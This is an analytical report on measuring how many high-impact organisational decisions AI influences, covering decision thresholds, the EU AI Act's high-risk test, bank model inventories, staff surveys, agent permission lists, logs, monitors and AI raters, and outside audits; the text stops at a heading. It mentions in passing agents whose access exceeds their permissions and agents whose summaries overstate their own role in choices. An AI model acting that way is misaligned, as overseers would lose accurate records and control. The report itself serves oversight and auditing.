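These figures can't show how many decisions a count would miss. Both surveys asked about work in general, so an employee who hid a chatbot's help with an email counts the same as one who hid its help with a budget. People who conceal their AI use from an employer may also conceal it from a survey, so the figures may be too low. Microsoft and KPMG sell AI products or advice about them, and both surveys predate the agents that companies now use. Still, if people are most reluctant to admit using AI for important tasks, a count will miss a larger share of high-impact decisions than of all decisions.

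A written briefing can hide AI's part in a decision even when nobody means to conceal it. If an analyst asks a chatbot to condense a 60-page proposal to two pages and the research director decides from that summary, the director and everyone who later reads the minutes can honestly report that the decision was made without AI.

AI can also affect how people see the options, which is harder still to record. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a language model set up to favour one side. Its suggestions shifted what participants wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards, and most participants did not notice the model's bias. The study covered one general question in a single session, so we can infer little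 from it about how long such effects last or whether experts are open to them. But an employee who drafts a proposal with an AI assistant may likewise come to prefer the option that the assistant described first or in most detail, and then defend it in a meeting as their own view.

An organisation can trace some of this by asking who prepared each document that reached the decision-makers, and with what tools. Where it can't establish the answer, it should record "unknown" rather than "no AI", because missing evidence doesn't show that AI wasn't used. In the earlier example, AI influenced 36 of 60 high-impact decisions in summer, or 60%. If the developer could rule out AI influence in only 10 of the other 24, the remaining 14 would be unknown, and the share could be anywhere from 60% to 83%.

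## When a decision counts as high-impact

An organisation also has to choose a threshold for which decisions count as high-impact. This affects both the number of high-impact decisions that AI influenced and their share of the total. For example, a developer that counts every commitment above $1 million might find 60 in a quarter, of which AI influenced 36 (60%). With a threshold of $250,000, it might find 150, of which AI influenced 120 (80%). The share is higher in the second case because agents did more of the work on the smaller commitments.

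### Six ways to draw the line

Every common criterion for "high-impact" misclassifies some decisions. In most of the examples below, the criterion leaves out a serious decision, but the reversibility rule includes a trivial one.

| Criterion | Example of a rule | A decision it misclassifies | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of domains | Count hiring, lending and training-run launches | Choosing the model that grades every safety test | Left out, because nobody put it on the list |
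| Threshold of effect | Count anything with a significant effect on somebody's life | A landlord's refusal of a tenant who then has nowhere to live | Left out, because the landlord assumed the tenant had other offers |
| Money limit | Count commitments above $1 million | Cancelling a $200-a-month backup of the only experiment records | Left out, although the records are worth far more than the backup costs |
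| Reversibility | Count whatever the organisation cannot undo | Deleting an obsolete test file | Included, because the deletion is permanent, though harmless |
| People affected | Count decisions that affect over 1,000 people | Refusing one patient an urgent operation | Left out, because it affects one person |
| Rank of the signatory | Count whatever a vice-president must sign | An engineer giving an agent write access to the company's finished models | Left out, because access needs no senior signature |

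Domain lists, money limits and ranks are easy to check, since two people with the same records will usually reach the same answer, but they measure impact only indirectly. A threshold based on a decision's effect, which US federal agencies use for their own AI, addresses impact directly but requires somebody to forecast it. Rank is probably the weakest of the six criteria, because a company can lower its count by letting junior staff sign off on decisions.

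How much the organisation would lose if it discovered a mistake a month later is a better measure of reversibility than whether the decision can be undone. By this measure, the cancelled backup counts as high-impact and the test file does not.

An organisation can also combine criteria, counting decisions that meet any of them or only those that meet all of them. Counting decisions that meet any criterion seems safer for oversight, because missing a serious decision can do far more harm than reviewing a harmless one, which may waste an hour. However, adding a criterion later can then raise the count even if the organisation's behaviour stays the same.

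### The EU's test for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act imposes requirements on two groups of "high-risk" AI systems. Article 6(1) covers AI in products, such as a safety component of a machine, if EU law requires an independent body to assess the product. Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems whose purpose appears in Annex III, an unusually detailed list of uses in eight domains: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

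The list of high-risk systems is exhaustive. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), it includes systems that score a person's creditworthiness but not those that score only companies. Scoring for a company loan is excluded even if the lender also assesses the owner who backs the loan.

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, applies the Annex III test before selling the system or putting it into use.

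1. The provider checks whether the intended purpose includes a listed use. Its instructions, sales materials and technical documents all count as evidence. If they present a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything, and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as intended.
2. If the purpose is on the list, the provider checks whether the system meets one of the four conditions for exemption in Article 6(3).
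3. The provider checks for profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate a person. A listed system that does this is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions.
4. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

Meeting any one of the following conditions is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting university applications by level of study.
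- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusual grades, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim.

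The exemption exists because a system doing only these things typically does not "materially influence" the outcome. The Commission reads the conditions narrowly. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but it loses the exemption if it labels some documents "less useful". A recommendation on an individual case is not preparatory. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself exempt a system. Nor does splitting the work among several agents, because the Commission assesses agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

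Under this test, the loan-scoring decisions from the earlier example count as high-impact, because scoring a person's creditworthiness is a listed use and no exemption applies. The score is a judgement about the applicant, so producing it is neither procedural nor preparatory, and there is no earlier human assessment for it to improve or be compared with. Scoring is also profiling, which would rule out an exemption anyway. The work of the agents that planned the training run doesn't count, however much the run costs, because Annex III doesn't list AI research.

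An organisation can't simply reuse the EU's high-risk label to count high-impact decisions, because the Act classifies systems. The same scoring system is high-risk whether it assesses a €300 overdraft or a mortgage, and it is high-risk before anyone has used it. Article 6(3) also mixes a decision's impact with the AI's influence on it. The tool that sorts university applications can be exempt because it contributes little to the admission decision, even though that decision may shape an applicant's life. An organisation that merges the two judgements can't tell whether a decision was left out of its count because little was at stake or because AI had little influence.

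Providers assess their own systems, and an exemption spares them most of the Act's obligations. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but they first have to notice it, which the public register helps them do. The Commission proposed ending registration for exempt systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act. Parliament and the Council kept the duty but simplified what providers must submit, according to the briefing *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026). *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the reduced information will make systems hard to track across countries.

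The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the obligations for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Neither the delay nor the shorter registration form changes what counts as high-risk. The Commission's guidelines could affect that in practice, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the guidelines in draft in May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

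### How often the test gives a clear answer

Early evidence suggests that many systems are hard to classify. The German initiative appliedAI assessed 106 AI systems used in companies against drafts of the EU AI Act (*AI Act*, 2023). It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

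The 40% doesn't measure how ambiguous the Act is today. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* lists several limitations: the analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption, most of the systems were industrial, and some were unclear only because the researchers knew too little about them. The exemption may have settled some of these cases, but it also requires new judgements about what is "narrow" or "preparatory".

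In a later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute classified the riskiest AI use of 628 German startups. It combined legal expertise, classification by language models and manual validation. This is a practical way to process hundreds of cases, but checkers who see the model's label first may follow it instead of classifying the case independently, as participants in the hiring experiment followed AI recommendations.

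*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) tested how practitioners at one large company apply the Act. Eleven employees first classified their own AI projects with an online questionnaire while the researchers watched. Half of those who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the questionnaire without help. Several had considered how their system might be misused instead of its intended use, which often led to the wrong category. Another 67 employees then used an improved version alone, and 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of the 21 named the question about whether other EU product laws require an outside assessment, which takes detailed knowledge of up to 20 laws to answer.

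These figures measure difficulty and confidence, and two confident people can still disagree. Schnitzer and colleagues mention an earlier test of whether people without legal training could classify systems accurately, but it used a draft of the Act. An organisation could test agreement on its own threshold by having two people, or a person and a language model, label the same 50 written decisions independently, then comparing their labels.

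### Materiality in bank model inventories

Banks have been ranking automated tools by importance for much longer. US regulators issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on models in general in 2011. In April 2026 they replaced both with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies. In this guidance, a "model" is a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A formula that predicts mortgage losses is one example. Banks commonly keep an inventory of these models.

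The guidance ranks models by materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the model is for, which the bank judges qualitatively. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally ranks higher, even if its portfolio is small. The bank then oversees its more material models more rigorously. It could, for instance, put every model that covers over $1 billion or serves a regulatory purpose in a top tier, other models above $50 million in a middle tier and the rest in a bottom tier. The regulators leave such cut-offs to each bank.

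Materiality is separate from what the guidance calls inherent risk, which depends on the model's complexity, assumptions and data. A simple model for $20 billion of mortgages is more material than a complicated one for $5 million of loans against paintings, although the complicated one may be wrong more often. A count of high-impact decisions needs to separate impact from the chance of error in the same way. If a developer rated impact by the chance of error, decisions would drop out of the count as its agents became more reliable, even though a rare failure would do just as much damage.

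Banks also keep track of the models they consider immaterial and watch for conditions that could make them material. An AI developer could do the same with decisions just below its threshold.

The 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or AI agents. The regulators' only stated reason is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The older methods could fit them badly, since a bank can compare a model's predicted losses with actual losses, but an agent's memo may contain no single estimate to compare. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced a public request for information on AI. In July, the consultancy CRA (2026) still described the request as planned.

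Until the regulators go further, banks must work out their own controls for these tools. The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers. Because it excludes these tools, a bank could follow it and still have an inventory that lists its credit-scoring formula but omits the agent that summarises the same applicant's file. An inventory that starts from decisions would be more likely to include both.

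### A company's own matrix

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) offers managers a simpler method, which sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data settle the answer) and risk (the consequences of getting it wrong). Its examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than 50 AI agents in early 2026. The researchers, from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research and the University of Münster, interviewed 27 executives at nine companies.

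| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One NZ | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign | Automate, and monitor the results |
| Consequential | Low | High | Letting an agent upgrade a customer's plan | Set firm limits, and have people handle exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Generating ideas for a campaign | Experiment, and have people judge the output |
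| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | People lead, with analysis from AI |

Whether a decision is high-impact depends only on its risk, so a count should include both consequential and strategic decisions. Managers who count only the strategic ones, because those look like what executives do, would miss clear-cut decisions in which a mistake could affect thousands of customers. One NZ's leaders treated these as serious and made it a fixed rule that the company must never get a customer's price wrong.

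Ambiguity is still worth recording because it affects what kind of oversight would help. A reviewer can check a price against a price list, but has no such reference for how to balance a network's reliability against its cost.

The matrix does not specify how large a loss is "significant". It also puts size and reversibility on one scale. Low-risk decisions have little impact and can be reversed, while high-risk ones have a large impact and are often harder to reverse. Managers must decide for themselves how to classify a large loss that they could recover within a day, or a small loss that is permanent. The interviews are a reasonable basis for describing how companies divide work between people and AI, but they don't show that two managers would classify the same decision the same way.

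### Judging impact before and after the event

However carefully an organisation words its threshold, it must apply the threshold before knowing what will happen. This is especially hard in AI research. For example, if the committee's training run were expected to cost $20 million over 40 days, any sensible rule would mark it as high-impact. But if the committee stopped the run after two days, the developer would lose only about $1 million.

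A month earlier, an agent had proposed raising the cut-off on the filter that removes low-quality web pages from the training data. An engineer accepted the change in a minute, at almost no cost. If the filter also removed most of the text in several languages, and nobody noticed until the run had finished, fixing the model could mean spending the $20 million again. The filter change would then have mattered more than the launch. It would not have counted as high-impact under a spending threshold, a rule about senior signatures, or a list limited to launches, reallocations of computing power and releases.

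Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that flaws in a trained model may never be discovered and are expensive to fix because the developer must retrain the model. They propose that auditors question researchers about their "contributions", which they define by purpose and effect rather than size. Adding a new dataset or changing the training recipe can qualify, so the filter probably would too. But someone has to recognise in advance that a small change to the data could have a large effect.

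A developer can keep two labels for each decision. It would set the first when it makes the decision, according to the worst plausible consequences, and never change it. It would set the second a fixed time later, say after a year, according to what happened. If it records 1,000 research decisions and marks 60 as high-impact in advance, the results might look like this:

| Label in advance | Serious consequences within a year | No serious consequences found | Total |
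|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| Not high-impact | 6 | 934 | 940 |

The 51 are not mistakes, because a launch that went well could still have wasted $20 million. The six are more informative because they show what the rule failed to cover. If four of them concerned training data, the developer should add changes to data to its list for the next period.

The organisation should not go back and relabel the six decisions as high-impact. Older decisions have had more time to cause visible harm, so relabelling would raise the counts for past quarters more than for recent ones, and could make the counts appear to decline over time. The number of known serious consequences is also a minimum, since some flaws stay hidden.

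### Small decisions that add up

An agent that grants 1,000 requests for computing time at $10,000 each commits $10 million, but none of its decisions counts as high-impact if the threshold is $1 million per decision. How dangerous this is depends on whether the errors are connected. If each grant has a separate 1% chance of being wasted, the developer should expect to lose about 10 grants, or $100,000, and losing everything is practically impossible. If there is instead a 1% chance that one flaw in the agent spoils every grant, the expected loss is still $100,000, but the developer could lose the whole $10 million.

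The second case is quite plausible because all 1,000 decisions come from the same model with the same instructions. Different managers would probably not all make the same mistake. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess the combined risk from their models, including where several rely on the same data, assumptions or methods.

A developer could apply its money limit to the quarterly total that each agent commits under one set of instructions. The decision to let the agent grant requests would then count as high-impact, with the 1,000 grants recorded beside it. The developer would have to fix the grouping in advance, because dividing the same work among 20 agents would reduce each agent's total to $500,000, which is under the limit.

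### When the context changes

The stakes of a decision can grow after someone has made it. Suppose the engineer first used the stricter filter in March, as a routine choice for a small experimental model that the team planned to throw away. In June, a template applied the same setting to the $20 million run, and nobody reconsidered its impact because nobody had to choose the filter again.

A system's risk can rise when its use changes. Under the AI Act, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider further analysis when they extend a model beyond its original use. At One NZ, marketing teams first used agents to generate content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. Sebastian and colleagues describe this as a move from low to high risk.

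In each case, somebody has to notice the new use. An AI developer could partly automate this for settings that its systems record. Before any run above a set cost, software could list every inherited setting that nobody has reviewed for a run of that size. The team would then rate the filter again as part of the June commitment and leave the March label unchanged. The software wouldn't detect changes outside the records, such as a customer using a research model's answers to make medical decisions.

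### Whose loss counts

Some disagreements about impact are about whose losses matter. The AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as potential "adverse financial consequences", and Sebastian and colleagues define high risk by financial, operational or reputational impact.

These starting points can rank the same two systems in opposite order. A system that decides on personal loans of up to €5,000 is high-risk under the Act, but a large bank might consider it immaterial if the whole portfolio is small. A system that rates large companies for loans falls outside Annex III, although a flaw in it could cost the bank hundreds of millions.

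The people who might lose most from a decision in AI research are often outside the company. If a developer loosens a filter that removes instructions for growing dangerous viruses, it loses almost nothing, and its model may even score better in biology. Any serious harm would fall mainly on the public. Staff who rate impact by the company's own losses would therefore give a low rating to a decision that a public health official would probably call the most important of the quarter.

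No definition can settle that dispute, but an organisation can be open about it. It could rate the possible loss separately for itself, for the people the decision directly affects and for the wider public, then count the decision if any of the three ratings passes its threshold. Publishing the three totals beside the overall count would let readers see the figure for the harm they care about most, such as harm to the public. Employees would still be rating harms to outsiders that their employer may prefer to play down, so an outside auditor should also rate a sample of the decisions, including some the organisation didn't count.

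## How AI developers can collect the counts

Once a developer has settled its definitions, it can find the decisions that meet them by asking the people involved, listing what its agents have permission to do, counting from the agents' logs, or having an AI model rate its internal records. Outsiders can't do this without the company's help. As Anthropic acknowledges, public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so direct evidence has to come from inside the companies.

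### A survey at sign-off

Of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose for automated AI research, the seventh comes closest to a count of AI-influenced, high-impact decisions. It is a staff survey about research priorities, training runs, the division of computing power and model deployments. For each decision, respondents would select every statement that applies:

- AI generated the initial options, and people chose among them.
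- AI provided analysis or brought together data that informed the decision.
- AI drafted the memo or other documents.
- People adopted AI's recommendations without significant changes.
- AI raised risks or concerns that changed the decision.

Respondents would then rate how crucial AI was on a Likert scale, such as one from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("essential"), with room for comments. Finally, they would describe how people oversaw the AI.

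For the training run in the earlier example, a committee member would certainly select analysis and drafting, because agents reviewed the old experiments and wrote the memo. The statement about adopting recommendations is harder to judge, because the committee asked for one change to the budget and members might disagree about whether it was significant.

Only the statement about risks requires AI to have changed the decision. The others show only that AI was present or that people relied on it. If an agent overlooks a serious risk, there is no statement to select, even if the committee would have cancelled the run if it had known about the risk.

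A developer could base its count on the rating. The number of statements selected doesn't work as a score, because tidying a memo's wording and writing the whole memo both count as drafting. Of 60 high-impact decisions in a quarter, staff might select at least one statement for 54, give 36 a rating of 3 or more, and give 12 a rating of 4 or more. The developer could report 54, 36 or 12 as the number of AI-influenced decisions, so it should choose the cut-off before the quarter begins and keep the full set of ratings.

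The question on oversight would work better with fixed answers, because "human review" could mean a glance at the memo or a week spent checking the experiment records. A developer could offer four choices: nobody checked the AI's output, somebody read it, somebody compared it with some of the original records, or somebody repeated the analysis. The committee in the example would have to choose "somebody read it".

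If the survey is part of the sign-off, people answer while they remember what happened, and the developer can withhold approval until they complete it. This suits launches, deployments and large transfers of computing power. Research priorities may shift over months without a formal sign-off, so the developer would have to ask about them at a regular planning meeting.

Who answers the survey also matters, because the person who approves a run knows how much the memo affected the decision, while the person who prepared the memo knows what the agents did. If both spend ten minutes on a form for each of 60 decisions, the survey takes 20 hours of staff time a quarter.

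Chan and colleagues call this data collection relatively straightforward, but they rate the feasibility as low to moderate because the definitions have to be worked out first. They still consider the survey one of the most practical ways for a company to start tracking how automation affects oversight. One alternative, tracing defects in AI-generated work back through every review, would take much more effort.

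They rate its sensitivity as high and warn that researchers could have reputational reasons to understate AI's involvement. For example, a director who approved a $20 million run after reading only an agent's memo may not want that on file. Each form belongs to a decision with known signatories, so leaving names off wouldn't make it anonymous, but an outside organisation could collect the forms and give the company only the totals. At a company that sells AI agents, some staff may instead have an incentive to exaggerate how much they use them.

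Chan and colleagues also caution that the survey doesn't measure the quality of the decisions. If decisions are poor when AI is heavily involved, a high count would exaggerate how much of the research AI can take over, or how much it speeds up progress.

Existing surveys at AI companies give some reason for caution. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get survey answers that match what happened.

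In a later example, self-reports differed widely from another measure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls and interviews that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR's central estimate was that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, since a researcher who finishes tasks faster may still have to wait for computing power or for other people, but the staff's figure doesn't measure the speed of research as a whole.

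The checklist should be more reliable than these productivity estimates because it covers recent events that somebody can check in a file's history, such as whether AI drafted a memo. Nobody can check the rating of how crucial AI was in this way, so it probably has the same weaknesses as the productivity estimates.

### Lists of what agents may do

Chan and colleagues' last metric is the permission list. A developer would list actions such as changing production code (the code its live systems run), starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. For each action, it would record how much human approval, if any, an agent needs by default, and any notable exceptions.

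They rate this as moderately to highly feasible, because a company that uses agents already has to decide what those agents can access. They also rate its sensitivity as moderate to high, since a detailed list could reveal weaknesses in the company's security. A summary would reveal less, for instance that agents can't change production code on their own.

A list of agents' permissions can't produce a count by itself, because it doesn't show how often agents use each one. It does help the developer find decisions that a survey would miss, because the survey form is attached to sign-offs and some actions need no approval.

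The list can also give earlier warning. Chan and colleagues point out that many of their metrics measure automation that has already occurred. But a new permission to start large runs without approval would appear on the list before any agent had used it.

The main weakness is that formal permissions may not match practice. Managers might grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them. Suppose the list requires a person to approve every run that costs over $100,000, and agents start 40 such runs in a quarter. The logs might show that somebody opened the plan before approving 28 of the runs, that another nine were approved within ten seconds, and that three went ahead under an exception from the spring. Anyone who read only the list would assume that a person had considered all 40.

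An agent's technical access can also exceed its formal permissions. If it works through an engineer's account, it may be able to do everything the engineer can. The developer should therefore compile the list from both its access settings and its written policies, and note where they differ.

Chan and colleagues mention two further problems. Actions have to be specific enough to mean something, but general enough to compare across companies with different systems. The list also doesn't account for reliability, although an agent that rarely makes mistakes may need less supervision than one that often does, even if both have the same permissions.

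### Counting from agents' logs

Agents' logs record what happened, and cover far more of it than any survey could. Anthropic used such logs to count more than a billion agent "decisions" in August 2026. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform that month. A monitor blocked one in 47,000 of the "decisions", or roughly 21,000.

The arithmetic suggests that each "decision" is a single action. If 30,000 agents worked around the clock throughout August, a billion decisions would come to about one every 80 seconds for each agent. That rate is plausible for commands and file edits, but not for commitments of money or computing power. The calculation is rough because the billion may include decisions by agents on other platforms.

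The number of blocked actions isn't a count of high-impact decisions either. The monitor might let an agent with permission start a $20 million run, yet block the deletion of a worthless file. The number of blocks also depends on what the monitor is set to flag as a threat and how strict it is, so a change of settings could double the number even if the agents' behaviour didn't change.

A developer can turn a count of actions into a count of decisions by using its permission list to select the types of action that could commit the organisation, then grouping the actions that belong to the same commitment. For example, a billion actions might include 50,000 that start a computing job. Of these, 400 might exceed the cost limit but belong to just 25 training runs, because agents restart a job whenever hardware fails.

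Software could do some of this sorting. For a separate metric on computing power, Chan and colleagues suggest one classifier that labels the jobs sent to a company's chips and another that labels its internal agent and chat logs. A developer that linked the two sets of labels could see which agents had worked on a training run before its launch.

A classifier could also rate the actions themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse millions of interactions between people and agents. It examined how much autonomy people gave the agents, how that changed with experience, which fields the agents worked in, and whether their actions were risky.

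This study covered how people use Anthropic's products, so it doesn't measure how many important decisions agents influence at any one organisation. The data came from Anthropic's coding agent and its public API, the interface through which other software uses its models. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agents' tool calls (requests to use a tool, such as a search engine or a file editor) through the API. An average risk rating across all those calls would therefore largely reflect programming.

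A developer could apply the same approach to its own agents by rating each action for risk and reversibility. This should catch an agent that deletes the only copy of a dataset, but it would probably miss the agents that planned the training run. Their most consequential action was saving a memo, which looks harmless and is easy to undo. Any damage would come later, after five people had read the memo and approved the run. Developers can therefore use logs to identify decisions that agents carry out much better than decisions on which they advise, and only the survey includes direct questions about advice.

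### AI models as raters

Anthropic built its R&D Automation Index, which it describes as a prototype, by gathering internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, and having its own models rate how much of each piece of work AI had done. The ratings follow Epoch AI's scale of automation levels (AL).

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
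| AL0 to AL2 | From nothing to less than a collaborator's part | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task, under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, plans the work, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | None |

Mint reports the 26%, a combined share of over 90% for AL3 and above, and no AL5 in any measured area. The other two shares can be calculated by subtraction. In February, AI led less than 1% of the work.

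The share of work that AI leads depends on whether work is counted in tasks or hours. Suppose AI leads one task that takes 50 hours, and people do 50 one-hour tasks on their own. AI leads about 2% of the tasks but 50% of the hours. Neither percentage shows which tasks influenced an important decision.

The levels also don't measure how much AI influences decisions. A person supervises at AL4, so people could formally approve every decision in the 26%. The absence of AL5 doesn't mean that people reach decisions independently of AI. The planning of the example training run would rate no higher than AL4 because people requested the memo and approved the plan, even though the committee knew only what the agents had told it.

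The result depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between "close human direction" and supervision. Over 64% of the work is at AL3, just below that line. If the rater read "supervises" slightly more broadly and moved a tenth of that work to AL4, the AI-led share would rise from 26% to about 32%.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. An agent might write in its summary that it chose the data mix when a researcher had specified it. A rater that reads the summary would wrongly credit the agent with the choice, and a rater based on the same model may be especially likely to accept the agent's account.

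Replacing the model that rates the records can also create a false trend. If a developer rates February's records with one model and August's with a newer one, part of any change may come from the switch. The switch probably couldn't explain all of a rise from under 1% to 26%, but it might explain all of a later rise from 26% to 29%. The developer can check by having the new model rate a sample of the old records.

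With little extra work, an AI rater could be adapted to count decisions. For each decision, the developer would give it the memo, the minutes and the file histories, and have it complete the same checklist as the staff. Suppose staff report no AI involvement in 24 of 60 decisions, and the rater finds that five of those 24 drew on an agent's draft. A person would then need to examine only those five. The rater would still miss a lunchtime conversation, or a chatbot that somebody used on a personal phone.

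### Cost, coverage and manipulation

| Method | Main cost | What it covers | How somebody could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey at sign-off | Defining the decisions, then a few minutes per form | AI's advice and actions, but only for decisions with a sign-off | Respondents understate AI's part |
| Permission list | Collecting each team's rules and updating them | What agents may do, whether or not they do it | Managers write strict rules and grant exceptions freely |
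| Agents' logs | Storing and sorting very large records | Every action on monitored platforms, but nothing that people do alone | The company changes which actions count, or moves work to an unmonitored platform |
| AI rater | Computing power, and people to check a sample | Whatever staff and agents wrote down | The company selects the records, the instructions and the model |

The survey takes little effort for a few dozen decisions but is impractical for thousands of small ones. Logs and AI raters take more work to set up but little for each additional decision. A developer that wants to track many small decisions as well as the largest will probably need the survey as well as logs and AI raters.

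The survey would be the easiest source to manipulate, since someone who wanted to lower the count would only have to give a lower rating. Falsifying records that the company needs for other purposes is harder. Chan and colleagues expect frontier developers to track computing power meticulously, because they need the figures to control costs and plan infrastructure. Hiding a large training run would mean altering those figures, and the finance department would probably notice.

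The best starting point is the list of large jobs and model releases. The developer can then use the survey to establish how AI contributed to each one, logs and an AI rater to test the survey answers, and the permission list to find commitments that nobody signed. When the sources disagree, the developer should keep both answers on file, because an auditor can learn more from "the director reported no AI, but an agent wrote the draft" than from a single corrected label.

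Companies that use the same methods may still produce figures that aren't comparable. Chan and colleagues warn that developers could define tasks or credit AI differently, especially where the measure depends on judgement. One company might count a spelling check as AI drafting and another might not. Companies would need a shared form with worked examples before anyone could reasonably rank them.

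### Outside verification

Chan and colleagues accept that outsiders may have difficulty verifying figures that companies collect about themselves. They suggest that independent organisations corroborate the results, as some already do for benchmarks, or collect the data themselves under a standard procedure.

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives an idea of the effort involved. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of AI models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

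That work addressed how fast research was accelerating, which requires an estimate of how fast it would have gone otherwise. Checking a count of decisions should be simpler. An auditor could randomly sample decisions from the company's computing and release records, then compare the company's label for each one with the documents behind it. If the company had mislabelled six of 60 decisions, a sample of 20 would include at least one of the six about 92% of the time. The auditor has to sample from those records rather than the company's finished list, because the list would not include any decisions the company had left out.

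The public may not see everything an auditor sees. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up.

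Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the acceleration could help other developers go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is reasonable for research methods, but it applies less to a count of decisions, because competitors could learn little about training a model from the fact that AI influenced 36 of 60 decisions.

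Published counts could reveal how many large runs or releases a company has planned, especially if it gives a separate figure for each category. A developer could avoid this by publishing only the share, such as 60%, and giving the underlying numbers to an auditor or a government in confidence.

Private access also lets an outsider challenge how a company presents its results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August risk report. METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

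*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. Publicly, Anthropic said the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to two. A developer could likewise announce that AI influenced "less than half" of its high-impact decisions when its best estimate was 49% and it thought 55% quite possible. An auditor should therefore check the published wording as well as the data.

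Anthropic invited METR, and a company that expects a result it won't like can decline to invite anyone. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed should have more regular access. An evaluator who is present when a committee approves a training run could ask the members which of the original records they had opened, before anyone has a reason to reconstruct the answer.

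## What public inventories show about counting in practice

A December 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress wrote the annual list into law two years later. Agencies must also label the uses they consider high-impact. About 40 agencies now apply the same written definition to their own work and publish the results, so their inventories show how this kind of counting works when organisations assess themselves.

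The agencies reported 3,611 AI use cases for 2025 and labelled 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had 215 of the 445. These figures count the purposes AI is used for rather than decisions, but the agencies still had to judge what counts as one item, how much AI contributes and how much is at stake.

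### What goes on the list

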